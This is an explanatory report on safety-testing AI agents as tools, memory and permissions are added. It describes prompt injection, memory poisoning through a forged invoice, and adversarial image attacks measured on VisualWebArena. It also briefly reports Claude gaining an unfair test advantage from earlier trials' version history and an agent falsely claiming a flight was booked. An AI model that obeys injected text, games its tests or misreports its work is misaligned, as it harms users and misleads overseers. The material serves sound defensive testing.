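# Testing AI agents while tools, memory and permissions are being added

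## How an AI agent is assembled and what kinds of test exist

An AI agent combines a language model with software that lets it act, for example by reading files, searching a mailbox, running a program or making a payment. This software is called the scaffold, though many engineers say "harness". Without it, the trained model only turns text into more text. Developers usually build an agent in stages. They start with a model that chats, add a tool, then a memory, then a wider permission, and run safety tests along the way. Each addition raises the question of whether earlier test results still hold, and more generally whether tests of the parts predict what the assembled agent will do.

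### The loop

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes most agents as models that use tools in a loop and respond to what the environment sends back. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, goes through the steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The scaffold assembles a prompt. It holds standing instructions, a list of tools (each with a name, a description in ordinary words and the parameters it takes) and the user's request.
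2. The model produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder.
3. If the output is a tool call, the scaffold executes it and appends the result to the prompt.
4. The scaffold sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model produces an answer with no tool call in it.

The model only proposes actions, which the scaffold carries out. A description of each tool, and later the tool's results, reach the model only as text in the same growing prompt that holds the user's request.

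*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a pair, ⟨M, H⟩, of a model and its harness. The harness can affect test scores. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a comparison on 50 programming tasks in which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one scaffold and 12% in another. That is roughly one success against six, so the exact ratio means little, but the direction fits the other comparisons in the paper. A test result therefore applies to a configuration, meaning one exact combination of model, scaffold, tools, memory and permissions.

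Within one conversation, the growing prompt serves as memory, up to the limit of text the model can take in at once. A lasting memory store sits outside the model. The scaffold writes to it in one session and copies its contents into the prompt in another, so a document the agent read on Monday can affect what it does on Friday. When planning, the model sets out a series of steps before it acts (Codex gives it a tool for updating the plan). This makes longer tasks possible, but it also puts more actions between the user's request and the next time a person looks. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Singapore government agency IMDA, warns that the model can misread the user's intent when it plans, or drift away from an earlier plan.

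Permissions determine which tool calls run automatically, which need a person's approval and which the scaffold refuses. They differ from a sandbox, which is the technical boundary around the files, networks and processes that the agent can reach. Gertler and colleagues distinguish the two because either can fail independently of the other. A properly isolated agent can still destroy everything inside its own workspace, and an approval rule cannot contain a process that has already escaped. A rule in the standing instructions is not a permission in this sense, since the model may not follow it. When a new part is added to an agent, an existing protection may not cover it. Bolin notes, for example, that Codex's sandbox covers only Codex's own tool for running commands, so tools that the user connects from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

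### An assistant for the accounts office

Take a company that builds an assistant for its accounts office in six versions.

| Version | What the assistant can do | What the developers added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Chats | Model and standing instructions |
| 1 | Reads invoices and email | Tools that read |
| 2 | Remembers supplier details | A memory store that outlasts the conversation |
| 3 | Plans several steps | A planning step |
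| 4 | Sends email | A tool that reaches people outside the company |
| 5 | Pays known suppliers up to $500 | A payment tool, with permission to use it unasked below the limit |

Now a forger sends an invoice in the name of a real supplier of printer paper. The layout and amount are normal, but the bank account is new. The assistant extracts the account number correctly, and memory stores it under the supplier's name, replacing the old one. Three weeks later, a genuine invoice for $480 arrives from the same supplier. The assistant looks up the bank details, finds the supplier on the list of known suppliers, sees that $480 is below the limit, and sends the money to the forger's account.

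Every part did what its own test required. The reader copied the account number accurately, and the memory returned what had been stored in it. The payment tool was tested on whether it refuses unknown payees and sums above $500, and the supplier was a known payee. No test covered the requirement that mattered, that nobody changes a supplier's bank details without checking with the supplier by another route, because it didn't belong to any one part. This is a compositional failure, meaning unsafe behaviour that appears when parts are combined even though each passed its own safety test. The example is invented, but researchers have measured failures of this kind in experiments.

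*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes attacks that enter memory in one session and do harm in a later one. The delay makes them harder to spot because the write and the read each look normal, and no single session contains evidence of both.

The forged invoice is similar to prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. A forger using prompt injection might add a line telling the assistant to overwrite the supplier's record and mention it to nobody. This can work because tool results arrive as text in the same prompt as legitimate instructions. Chu attributes the problem to agents that treat such text as authoritative, although it comes from their least trustworthy source. IMDA reports a trial by Google and Singaporean government agencies in which an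 agent conversed with a malicious chatbot and, in some instances, went to arbitrary web addresses because the chatbot told it to. The forged invoice needs only a false fact in a plausible place, so a filter that searches for injected instructions would find none.

### Three levels of test

Software engineers sort tests by how much of the system is running. ASTQB's *Test Levels and Test Types*, part of a syllabus for professional testers, lists five levels. The first three, which cover single components, their integration and the whole system, are enough for agents.

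A component test runs one part with the others absent or replaced by stand-ins. For example, a tester sends the payment tool a request for $501 and checks that the tool rejects it. An integration test runs two or more real parts together to find faults in how they interact. For example, a tester passes invoices through the real reader into the real memory store and checks that each account number ends up under the right supplier. The standard example of an interaction fault, which appears in teaching slides from Brigham Young University, is the Mars orbiter that failed because one module assumed English units and another assumed metric.

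A whole-agent test runs the complete configuration on a full task, from request to final state. The tester asks the assistant to settle the week's invoices, then checks the bank ledger, because the agent's own report may be wrong. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking agent that may end by saying the flight is booked when the database holds no reservation. Testers also keep the trajectory, the full record of the run's messages, tool calls, results and changes of state, and use it to work out what went wrong.

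*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026), a study from BMW and Amazon Web Services, argues that developers mostly test the finished agent from the user's side, which is slow and expensive and makes the cause of a failure hard to find. It recommends the usual software testing pyramid, with many cheap tests of small parts, fewer tests of how those parts interact, and fewest of the whole agent.

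The component tests at the bottom of that pyramid often leave much of the code untested. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) examined ten widely used open-source agents, focusing on scaffold code that depends on the model's output, such as the code that interprets a tool call. The developers' own tests ran an average of 44% of those lines, with a range from 5% to 93%. Because a test can run a line without detecting a mistake in it, the researchers also planted artificial faults, and the existing tests caught about a third. Using their own test generator, they then found 122 real bugs, 88 of them previously unknown. These are programming errors and not necessarily safety failures, and the code that guards tool actions was generally better covered than the code that coordinates the agent's steps. Still, a developer who relies on component tests should first check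 how much of each component they cover.

No level of testing catches the forged invoice automatically. A whole-agent test would reveal the problem only if someone included a forged invoice and checked which account received the money.

### In what order to join the parts

Parts of a system can be integrated from the bottom up, from the top down, or all at once. In the scheme that York University (2008) teaches, bottom-up integration builds the lower parts first and tests them with drivers, which are throwaway programs that call the part under test. Top-down integration builds the upper level first and tests it with stubs, which are throwaway replacements for the parts underneath. All-at-once integration, which engineers call "big bang", uses neither drivers nor stubs.

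In the accounts assistant, the model and its loop are the top layer, and the tools and memory store are the bottom. A bottom-up team would write the invoice reader, the memory store and the payment tool first, and test each with a script that makes the calls a model might make. These tests give the same results every time and cost almost nothing to run, but the team learns nothing about the model's own choices until late. A top-down team would start with the real model and surround it with stubs: a mailbox of prepared invoices, a memory that always returns the same supplier record, and a payment tool that returns "paid" without moving money. The team would then replace the stubs with the real parts one at a time. An all-at-once team would assemble version 5 and switch it on, though it would probably still use a simulated bank because the assistant handles money.

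The six versions come closest to the top-down approach, except that version 1 has no payment tool at all, not even a fake one to be replaced later. This would hardly matter for an ordinary program, but it matters for an agent because the list of tools is part of the prompt. A model with a fake payment tool therefore gets a different prompt from a model with none.

Adding parts one at a time makes a failure easier to trace, because the last part added is the likely cause. After an all-at-once build, according to the BYU slides, "The system doesn't work, and you don't know why". But the fault can lie in an earlier part, as it does in the accounts assistant. Theft first becomes possible when version 5 adds the payment tool, which works correctly. The weakness dates from version 2, when memory began to accept bank details from any invoice, though it caused no loss at that stage.

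All of this depends on the quality of the stand-ins. Kohl and colleagues replace the model with a mock, an object that accepts the same calls and returns prepared answers, so that the rest of the agent behaves identically on every run. This is a good way to check whether the scaffold handles a given tool call properly, but it cannot show whether the real model would have made the call. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), stand-ins for tools need to reproduce both the tool's behaviour and the effect of its description on the agent's reasoning. IMDA recommends test environments that mirror real use as closely as possible, but also tells organisations to weigh that realism against the danger of giving an untested agent tools that affect the real world.

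### Why agents are harder to test than ordinary programs

An ordinary program usually does the same thing when given the same input, but an agent may act differently each time because its model generates output by sampling. Every result goes back into the prompt, so a small early difference can grow. A single pass is therefore little evidence that an agent is reliable. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials, which has only a 0.75³ ≈ 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

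Rare failures take more runs to detect. Suppose the assistant accepts forged bank details in 1% of runs. The chance that 100 test runs show no failure is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. It takes around 300 runs to reduce that chance to 5%. These calculations assume that the runs are independent, which they may not be. Anthropic found that its model Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by looking through the version history left behind by earlier trials.

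Correct behaviour is also hard to specify. Anthropic reports that in one test of airline bookings, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's author had foreseen, but the test marked it as a failure. On another benchmark, the same model first scored 42%. A researcher then found faults in the benchmark, including a grader that rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…, and the model scored 95% with the faults fixed and a less restrictive scaffold. Anthropic concludes that it is often better to grade what the agent produced than the path it took. This is sensible for measuring ability, but for safety the path can matter as much, because an assistant that pays every invoice correctly may also have emailed the supplier list to a stranger.

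A similar difficulty arises in the accounts office. Suppliers sometimes change banks, so an assistant has to update account numbers to be useful, but it would be dangerous for it to do so every time it is asked. Before anyone can write the test, somebody has to decide what counts as enough confirmation.

### Four views, and where they part

There are four main answers to the question of how to test an agent that is still under construction.

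- Test each component thoroughly and calculate the risk of the whole from the results, because there are too many combinations to run them all.
- Test only the complete agent, because parts behave differently in company and the complete agent is what people will use.
- Test each addition together with the parts it affects, which should expose faults of interaction without a full retest every time.
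- Restrict which combinations may exist, for instance by never letting one agent both read outside mail and move money, so that less depends on prediction.

Much of the disagreement is over facts, such as whether a model becomes less safe merely because it has tools, and whether testers should count all the forbidden actions it attempts or only those that take effect. People also disagree about whether the effects of components add up. If they do, testers can calculate the whole agent's risk from tests of its parts. But if some failures need several parts at once, as the forged invoice does, even thorough tests of single parts will miss them. Most whole-agent testing takes place in a sandbox, where an agent may act differently than it would with live permissions. Anyone who relies on a test result also needs to know how long it stays valid after someone updates the model or rewrites a tool's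 description.

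## The case for testing components and calculating the rest

Suppose the company sells its accounts assistant to other firms, with ten optional tools that each firm can switch on or off. That allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 configurations, without counting changes to the model or the memory store. No team will run full safety tests on all of them, but a team can test ten tools. This is the main argument for testing each part by itself, measuring what the parts pass to one another, and calculating how a given assembly will behave. Electrical engineers already work this way, using the limits on each component's data sheet instead of building every possible circuit.

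### What component tests do well

Whole-agent tests are expensive because each scenario needs many runs. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) estimates that detecting a ten-point fall in the success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real fall. Testing one change on 50 scenarios would therefore take 5,000 runs and cost $25,000 to $75,000, at $5 to $15 for a complex run on a leading model. Those prices are at the high end; the 7,605 runs in Bhardwaj's own experiments cost $227, or about three cents each. By contrast, a script that requests $501 from the payment tool costs almost nothing to run and gives the same answer every time. Tests on recordings are nearly as cheap. Four of the six kinds of test in Bhardwaj's framework use traces of earlier runs, with no new calls to the model.

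Component tests also help show which part is at fault. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 could carry out a statistical comparison when the researchers gave them clean input, but none passed that stage when they had to run the whole analysis themselves. The end-to-end result alone could not show whether the comparison or an earlier step had failed, so the researchers inserted correct inputs at two points in the agents' pipelines to find where the problem began.

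A stand-in can also produce rare failures on demand, such as a timeout or a half-finished reply. Few developers make full use of this. Xiong and colleagues sampled 700 decision points in scaffold code that depends on the model's output. Existing tests never reached half of them, and of those that handle error recovery, only 18% had tests for every outcome. Better stand-ins seem to help. The coding agent Kimi Code has reusable code for building realistic fake replies, and its tests ran 93% of the model-dependent lines. OpenClaw has many mocks, but its developers built them case by case, and its tests ran 57%. These are only two projects, and they differ in other ways. The researchers' own test generator, which emphasizes realistic stand-ins, caught only 43 of 250 bugs from the agents' histories, but the best general-purpose generator caught 2.

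Results from component tests also remain valid when other parts of the agent change. If the team replaces the memory store, the payment tool keeps the same code and limit, so its old tests still apply. Kohl and colleagues recommend testing the changed part and its interactions with other parts, which takes much less work than repeating every test.

### Holding the model's replies fixed

Kohl and colleagues use their mock model, which gives prepared replies, as one part of what they call structural testing. The scaffold also records the trajectory of each turn as a trace. The test passes only if its assertions about the trace are true, for example that the agent called a certain tool with certain parameters.

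One of their tests checks how an agent that helps drivers with their cars books an appointment for winter tyres. The booking comes up only after a greeting and a diagnosis of the vehicle, so the test scripts the model's side of those steps and switches to the live model when the driver asks for the tyres. The assertions check the trace for a call that lists free appointments and another that books one for the right reason. They don't depend on the wording of the agent's reply, so developers can translate the driver's messages into German or Chinese and keep the rest of the test.

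The meaning of a pass depends on how much of the model the test replaced. Say the team scripts a request to pay a known supplier $501, and the trace shows that the scaffold stopped and asked a person. This is a strong result, because the scaffold should do the same whichever model makes that request. The test doesn't show how often the real model would make the request, or whether it would split the invoice into two payments of $250.50 and stay below the limit. If the live model takes the last step, as in the winter tyre test, a pass shows that it chose correctly once, from that particular history. The team has to repeat the test to get a rate, and still won't know how often real conversations reach that point. Kohl and colleagues warn that an integration test with every part mocked reveals little about integration. Their evidence for the method is also qualitative, and they did not compare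 teams that used it with teams that did not.

A stand-in can mislead in less obvious ways. In *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) checked their measuring software with simulated models before running real ones. They judged the measurement invalid, even though the code and configuration were correct, because the simulated models recovered from errors by looking up the right answer directly, which no real model could do.

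Developers also rarely use these tests to check safety. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) found that conventional regression tests dominate in agent projects, while tests for hostile content or for actions that cross a boundary are much less systematic. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* cites a count showing that only 7–8% of tests in open-source agent projects covered security, performance and similar requirements.

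### Following an attack through the agent

Calculating anything about the whole agent requires numbers for what passes between its parts. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) provides such numbers for attacks. Its framework, Agent Robustness Evaluation, first represents the agent as a graph. The nodes are the agent's parts, the environment (such as a web page) and the end of the task. Each edge is an arrow that carries one node's output to the next. The attacker can change only their own material in the environment, such as the photo of a product they sell.

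The next step is to take each output that travels along an edge and work out how much harm it could do. Wu and colleagues define the adversarial influence of an output *c* as the tightest upper bound on the attack's expected success if that output goes forward and the attacker interferes with nothing further downstream. In a predictable environment this is either 0 or 1. A caption of a photograph, for example, scores 1 if a model that followed it perfectly would do what the attacker wants. The weight of an edge *e* is the average over all the outputs that it carries:

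λ(e) = E[AdvIn(c)], with c drawn from pₑ

Here pₑ is the distribution of outputs on the edge once the attacker has done their work upstream.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with an agent in which a captioner turns images into text for the policy model, which chooses actions. Suppose 80% of the captions contain instructions to pursue the attacker's goal, and the policy model follows half of those instructions. The edge into the policy model has a weight of 0.8, and the edge out of it has a weight of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The attack succeeds at most 40% of the time, but the first edge keeps its weight because a different policy model might follow every instruction.

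This is why developers can reuse the weights. The 0.8 depends only on the captioner and what comes before it, so it stays valid when the team changes the policy model, as long as "the upstream design remains fixed". The team has to measure the 0.4 again, but it already knows that the new figure cannot exceed 0.8, provided the attacker has no other route into the policy model. The method therefore needs only a ceiling on what each edge can carry, and the effects of parts don't have to add up as they would in an additive model.

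The researchers tested the framework on 200 tasks in VisualWebArena, a test environment with a shopping site, a classifieds site and a forum. Each task combined a request that an agent had already completed without interference, a conflicting goal for the attacker, and a script that checked whether the attacker's goal was met. In the experiments below, the attacker used knowledge of the captioner's internal parameters to make changes to a single image that were too small to notice. The attacker's text got into 92% of the captions, but the agent, with GPT-4o as its policy model, carried out the attacker's goal in 31% of cases, which means the policy model stopped about two thirds of the attacks that reached it.

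Wu and colleagues then added either an evaluator or a value function. The evaluator reads the record of a finished attempt and either accepts it or writes advice for a second try. The value function scores several possible actions so the agent can choose among them.

| Part added | Attack success before adding it | Added part not attacked | Added part and policy model both attacked | Only the added part attacked |
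|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 31% | 25% | 36% | 8% |
| Value function | 31% | 26% | 38% | 8% |

The edge weights show where the evaluator's totals come from. With a clean caption, the evaluator accepted bad first attempts in 18% of cases, and second attempts added 7%, for a total of 25%. With the attacker's caption, it accepted bad first attempts in 21% of cases. It also rejected some sound attempts, and in 6% of cases its advice for the second attempt helped the attacker. A component test of the evaluator on clean captions would have recorded only the improvement.

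A change of five percentage points on 200 tasks amounts to ten tasks, so the size of each change is uncertain, although the two parts gave similar results. The success rates are out of date, but the method of calculation still applies. Within the same study, the rates ranged from 67% for GPT-4V to 31% for its successor GPT-4o, and today's models are several generations newer.

Wu and colleagues also reused a weight from an earlier experiment. One defence, which had the main model describe each image separately and override any text that disagreed, reduced the captioner attack's success to almost nothing. In the earlier experiment, a different attack had corrupted 38% of the same model's image descriptions. The researchers could therefore put a ceiling of 38% on that attack's success against the new defence without running it. The ceiling may be well above the real rate, because the attacker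 achieved the goal in only 19% of cases in the earlier experiment. A team that relies on such ceilings will sometimes reject a safe design.

### Calculating reliability from the parts

Software engineers had worked on the same problem for ordinary failures, where there is no attacker. In *Theory of Software Reliability Based on Components*, Hamlet, Mason and Woit (2001) began by observing that the developer of a component cannot vouch for it in every use, because the developer cannot know how buyers will use it. But if each buyer has to test it again, there is much less point in buying it.

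Their answer is to divide the testing from the weighting. The developer sorts the component's possible inputs into classes, tests each class with random inputs, and publishes a failure rate for each. The buyer supplies the mix of inputs that the component will receive. If a share hᵢ of the inputs falls in class i, and the component fails on a fraction fᵢ of that class, its reliability is

R = Σ hᵢ(1 − fᵢ)

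The buyer next calculates the mix of inputs that the second component will receive. To do this, the buyer runs samples from each class through the first component, counts how many outputs fall into each of the second component's classes, and weights the counts by hᵢ. For two components in sequence, the buyer then multiplies their reliabilities.

An earlier workshop version, *Theory of System Reliability Based on Components*, works through an example with two small numerical programs. Negative numbers, zero and positive numbers make up 30%, 10% and 60% of the first program's inputs, and it fails on 1%, none and 0.1% of them. Its reliability is 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.999 ≈ 0.996. About 76% of its outputs are above 100, where the second program fails 2% of the time. The second program doesn't fail on any of the other inputs it receives here, so its reliability is about 0.985, and the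 sequence comes to about 0.981. (The printed total is 0.883, because of a slip that treats the first program as always failing on zero when it never does.)

The calculation is valid only if the failure rates were measured on inputs like those the component will receive in the system. Hamlet and colleagues say that a different mix of inputs ends up "invalidating the component test", so they recalculate the mix at every step. They concede that loops are harder than sequences, because the designer has to repeat the calculation for each pass. They also note that a tool for these calculations would do almost as much work as running the assembled system on a small set of tests, so it might be worth finishing the run and checking the answers. Mason (2002), in a thesis on the same subject, called composing reliabilities in this way "possible, if not currently plausible".

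Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) did a similar calculation for language models in *More Agents, More Reliable?*. Three models each read a saved web page about a chemical and listed its official hazard statements, and the system kept any statement that a majority reported. The researchers ran each model ten times on each of nine substances. They calculated from the models' separate results that the voting system would fail on 3.6% to 6.2% of requests. An estimate from the actual votes gave 1.2% to 5.0%, so the ranges overlap and the calculation was more cautious.

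This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The votes came from the same runs as the separate results, so the comparison checks consistency and does not test predictions on new cases. Using saved pages also left out two earlier agents, one that finds the page and one that captures it as images, so each model received exactly the inputs on which the researchers had tested it. The calculation also needs a failure rate for the code that joins the parts, because voting would lose most of its advantage over the second-best model if the voting step failed on 5% of requests.

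### When a new part changes the inputs

An agent under construction easily breaks the condition about inputs. Take the step in which the accounts assistant decides whether to pay an invoice, and suppose the team tests it before connecting the memory store, with staff typing in the supplier records. (The figures are invented.) When a supplier's bank details are the same as at the last payment, the step pays the wrong account 0.1% of the time. When the details are new, it does so 5% of the time. New details make up 1% of the test inputs, so

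R = 0.99 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.95 ≈ 0.9985

The team now connects the memory store, which updates a record whenever an invoice shows different details. As a result, 10% of the records that reach the payment step contain new details:

R = 0.90 × 0.999 + 0.10 × 0.95 ≈ 0.9941

Wrong payments have become about four times as common, although nobody has changed the payment step. With Hamlet's method, the team handles this by checking what comes out of memory and redoing one line of arithmetic.

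The forged invoice is a harder case. Apart from the occasional typing error, the new details that staff typed in came from suppliers who really had changed banks, whereas some of the new details in memory come from a forger. Both kinds belong to the class "new details", but the 5% failure rate comes from tests on genuine details, and the payment step might accept forged ones nearly every time. The formula still gives 0.9941. Hamlet and colleagues assume that inputs are spread evenly within each class, because a user can seldom say anything more exact, but an attacker looks for the inputs on which the component fails.

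Inputs can change a component's reliability even without an attacker. Noorain and colleagues gave models chains of tool calls in which the number returned by one call determined the correct next call. They scored each step with a correct history, then with the model's own history, including its mistakes. In chains of six calls, the small model Llama 3.1 8B got 57% of steps right with a correct history and 18% with its own.

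Most of that gap doesn't undermine the calculation. After one wrong number, the later numbers cannot match the answer key, and multiplying the rates for the separate steps already accounts for this. The researchers therefore scored the steps again, asking only whether each one followed correctly from the number the model had. By that measure, the two weakest models were still 15% and 32% less likely to be right after an earlier mistake. The uncertainty is wide, but the result suggests that a test on clean inputs overstates how well a weak model performs the same step on its own faulty output. Stronger models made few or no mistakes. Qwen 3.6 27B got all 298 steps right, so its results don't show what it would do on tasks hard enough to cause mistakes.

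### Measuring only the affected edges

Defenders of component testing can accept all this and still argue against a full retest. They can reply that when the team adds a part, it should work out which connections now carry different data and measure only those. Connecting the memory store does not change how accurately the invoice reader extracts an account number, so the team can keep that result. But the payment step now receives input from memory over a new connection. To test it, the team can save a few hundred records from memory, including some that began as forged invoices, and feed them to the payment step without running the rest of the assistant. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) reports losses of up to 40 accuracy points at the interfaces between stages of language-model pipelines, so connections like this one are worth testing.

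Edge weights could give an early warning about the forged invoice. The weight on the edge out of memory reflects the worst case for whatever comes later. If forged details enter memory and come out unchanged, the weight is close to 1, because a payment step that trusted the record would send the money to the forger. The team could discover this at version 2, three versions before the assistant can pay anyone. But the team would have to think of theft as the attacker's goal while the assistant still has no access to money, because the framework can't supply that goal.

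The reply works best for a pipeline, where material flows in one direction and a change near the end doesn't affect earlier steps. Most agents run in a loop, so the model and its tools are each upstream of the other. Wu and colleagues handle a second attempt by drawing the policy model twice in their graph, but an agent that makes 40 tool calls would need a very long graph, with a different prompt at each step.

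A new tool's description enters the prompt from the first step, even when the assistant is only reading mail. Strictly, then, adding a payment tool affects every edge that leaves the model, and measuring those edges again takes many runs with the live model, at prices similar to Bhardwaj's. The invoice reader and the $500 limit are ordinary code that never receives the tool list, so their tests remain valid for any input the team has already covered.

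## The case for testing only the complete agent

The invoice reader in the accounts assistant copies account numbers accurately. In version 1 this is harmless even when the invoice is forged, because the assistant cannot pay anyone. In version 5 the same accurate copy helps send $480 to a forger. People who want to test only the complete agent conclude that the reader is neither safe nor unsafe by itself, and that only the configuration a company deploys can pass or fail a safety test.

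People who hold this view can still use component tests to find bugs with little effort, but they don't accept passing those tests as a reason to release the complete agent. A new tool's description enters every prompt, which complicates component testing, but they regard this as normal.

### Two axioms about test data

The theory behind this view is older than language models. In *Axiomatizing software test data adequacy*, Weyuker (1986) studied adequacy criteria, which are rules for deciding when a program has been tested enough, such as "run every line at least once". She set out axioms that a sensible criterion should satisfy and found that only two of the five existing criteria she checked satisfied them all. Two of her axioms concern programs made of parts.

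The anticomposition axiom holds that adequate tests of two parts may be inadequate for the two together. Take a program that runs P and then Q:

```
P:  if the invoice gives no quantity:   q = 0
    otherwise:                          q = the quantity given

Q:  if the user wants the unit price:   answer = total / q
    otherwise:                          answer = total
```

Suppose the criterion is that the tests must take every path through the code. In one test, the invoice has no quantity and the user wants the total. In another, the invoice is for four boxes and the user wants the unit price. Together the tests take both paths through P and, with the values P passes to it, both paths through Q. Both tests pass. But the combined program has four paths, and it divides by zero on one that neither test takes, where the invoice has no quantity and the user wants the unit price.

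The antidecomposition axiom runs in the other direction: adequate tests of a whole program may be inadequate for a part inside it. Here Q should return the size of a number without its sign, and it has a bug:

```
Q(x):  if x < 0:    return x       (wrong: it should return -x)
       otherwise:   return x

P(y):  return Q(y * y)
```

A square is never negative, so P always gives the right answer and no test of P can expose the bug. If someone then takes Q out of P because it has worked for years, and uses it on refunds recorded as negative amounts, they will get wrong answers.

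Because of antidecomposition, the company that sells its assistant with ten optional tools has no general guarantee that testing the version with all ten switched on covers every smaller version. For example, an assistant that uses the email tool to confirm a supplier's new bank details may pay without checking when that tool is switched off.

Rosenblum (1997), in *Adequate Testing of Component-Based Software*, pointed out that the axioms only assert that such programs exist, so they describe the worst case. They also assume that one part simply runs after another, and that testers satisfy their criterion completely, which rarely happens. An inadequate set of tests doesn't imply a fault, since all four paths might have worked. Rosenblum's alternative leaves room for component tests. Like Hamlet and colleagues, he judged them by the inputs that the surrounding program actually sends. He proved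 that tests can be adequate for a component in general but inadequate for its use in a particular program, and the reverse.

Weyuker's axioms apply to agents only by analogy, because a model has no lines or branches that correspond to its decisions, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* reports that no widely accepted measure of adequacy exists for agents. But the worry behind the axioms is stronger for agents, because an agent's parts don't run once in sequence. Kaiser and Perry (1988), in *INFUSE Test Management*, gave anticomposition more weight where P and Q call each other repeatedly, because each can then change the conditions the other meets in ways that a stand-in would not reproduce. A model and its tools run in a loop of this kind.

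### Good parts in a new setting

Kaiser and Perry applied Weyuker's axioms to object-oriented programming and concluded that programmers must retest inherited code in most new contexts. In this style of programming, a class bundles data with the procedures that act on it. A programmer can create a subclass that inherits everything in an existing class and adds to it. Many people assumed that inherited code, once tested, needed no further tests, and Kaiser and Perry had expected to find that reuse saves testing.

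Their example is a class that manages windows on a screen and has a well-tested procedure for blanking the screen. A programmer adds a subclass with a new procedure that puts a picture in the background. The old procedure is unchanged, but it now wipes out the picture if it runs second, and if it runs first, the picture spoils the blank screen. The subclass depended on its parent, as everyone knew, but the inherited procedure's correctness surprisingly also depended on what the subclass added.

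They allowed one exception, the "pure extension", in which the new data and procedures neither affect the old ones nor are affected by them. A new tool may well be a pure extension for the code that enforces the $500 limit, but it seldom is for the model.

Larger systems have the same difficulty. In *Architectural Mismatch* (1995), Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom described building a design tool called Aesop from four existing packages: a database, a graphics toolkit and two systems for passing messages. Other projects had used all four, the source code was available, and each seemed to work when the team first tried it. The team planned for six months and one person-year of work, but the first prototype took two years and nearly five person-years.

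One of the worst problems was deciding which package would control the program. Three of the four had their own event loop, the part of a program that waits for something to happen, such as a mouse click or a message, and then calls the right procedure. Each package was designed for its own loop to be in control, and the loops were incompatible. The team had to work out how the graphics toolkit's loop functioned and rewrite it to check for the other system's messages. They never managed to adapt the third loop. Garlan and colleagues named this kind of conflict architectural mismatch. It occurs when developers build parts on different assumptions about the surrounding system, which they almost never write down.

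The forged invoice fits the description. The memory store works on the assumption that whoever writes to it has checked the facts, and the payment step works on the assumption that memory holds only checked facts. But Aesop's problems were obvious because the system would not run properly, whereas the assistant pays the forger without any sign of trouble. Garlan and colleagues also recommended documenting the assumptions so that designers could detect conflicts early, which a team can do long before it has a complete agent to test.

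Telephone engineers call a related problem feature interaction. Research on it already had three main branches when Calder, Kolberg and colleagues reviewed it in *Feature interaction* (2003). Suppose a colleague rings an office phone that is in use. Call waiting would signal the second call on that phone, while internal call forwarding would send it to another phone. Each feature works on its own, but the exchange cannot do both with one call. Nortel's *Features and Services Fundamentals* (2008), a manual for an office phone system, gives internal forwarding precedence. It has similar rules for combining call waiting with call parking, call pickup and other features.

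The *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* says that features are popular because they are easy to add, but that their interactions are hard to understand because they are implicit in the combination. It lists signals with more than one meaning as one cause of these interactions. Agents are an extreme case, because an instruction from the user and a sentence in a stranger's email both reach the model as text. Still, Nortel's rules mostly concern two features at a time. Engineers could find such conflicts by testing pairs, so the history of telephony is a better argument for testing combinations than for testing only the finished system.

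### What the laboratories say

AI companies now describe their own evaluations in ways consistent with this view. Anthropic writes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and the model working together, and advises that the agent should work roughly the same way in testing as in production.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) adds that the scaffold can determine whether a capability appears in a test. A model may finish a long task in a scaffold that saves its progress and retries failed actions, but never finish it in a simpler one. In OpenAI's example, GPT-5.5 did better on simulated networks for practising cyberattacks when the scaffold used compaction, which preserves the relevant information as the record of a run grows. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the token budget in a similar test from 10 million to 100 million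 (tokens are the units of text that a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI therefore wants reports to state the model, its reasoning setting, the tools, the scaffold, the safeguards and the budget.

This evidence is weaker for safety than for ability, because most of it concerns what a model can do when testers try to draw out its best performance. OpenAI explicitly leaves open how to evaluate misalignment, or what a model tends to do, and says that the effect of scaffolds on such tests needs more work. Gringras has run a large experiment on scaffolds and safety. OpenAI recommends using the strongest credible scaffold to estimate a capability, and a shared scaffold or fixed set of scaffolds to compare models, but it doesn't insist on testing the deployed product. The whole-agent view is most convincing for claims about one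 exact agent, such as the claim a company makes when it decides whether to release its accounts assistant.

### A test of complete agents in ordinary use

The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea published such a test in June 2026. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues looked for leaks of sensitive information when nobody was attacking the agent. Each institute designed six office and personal tasks, such as welcoming a new employee, handling a refund or booking a flight. The agents worked with files, databases, email, calendars and other tools, which also contained material irrelevant to the task. Another model played the user.

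The institutes wrote 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria for each task, some for correctness and some for safety. A model graded each full trajectory against these criteria. People rechecked about a tenth of the trajectories and agreed with the grader on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's.

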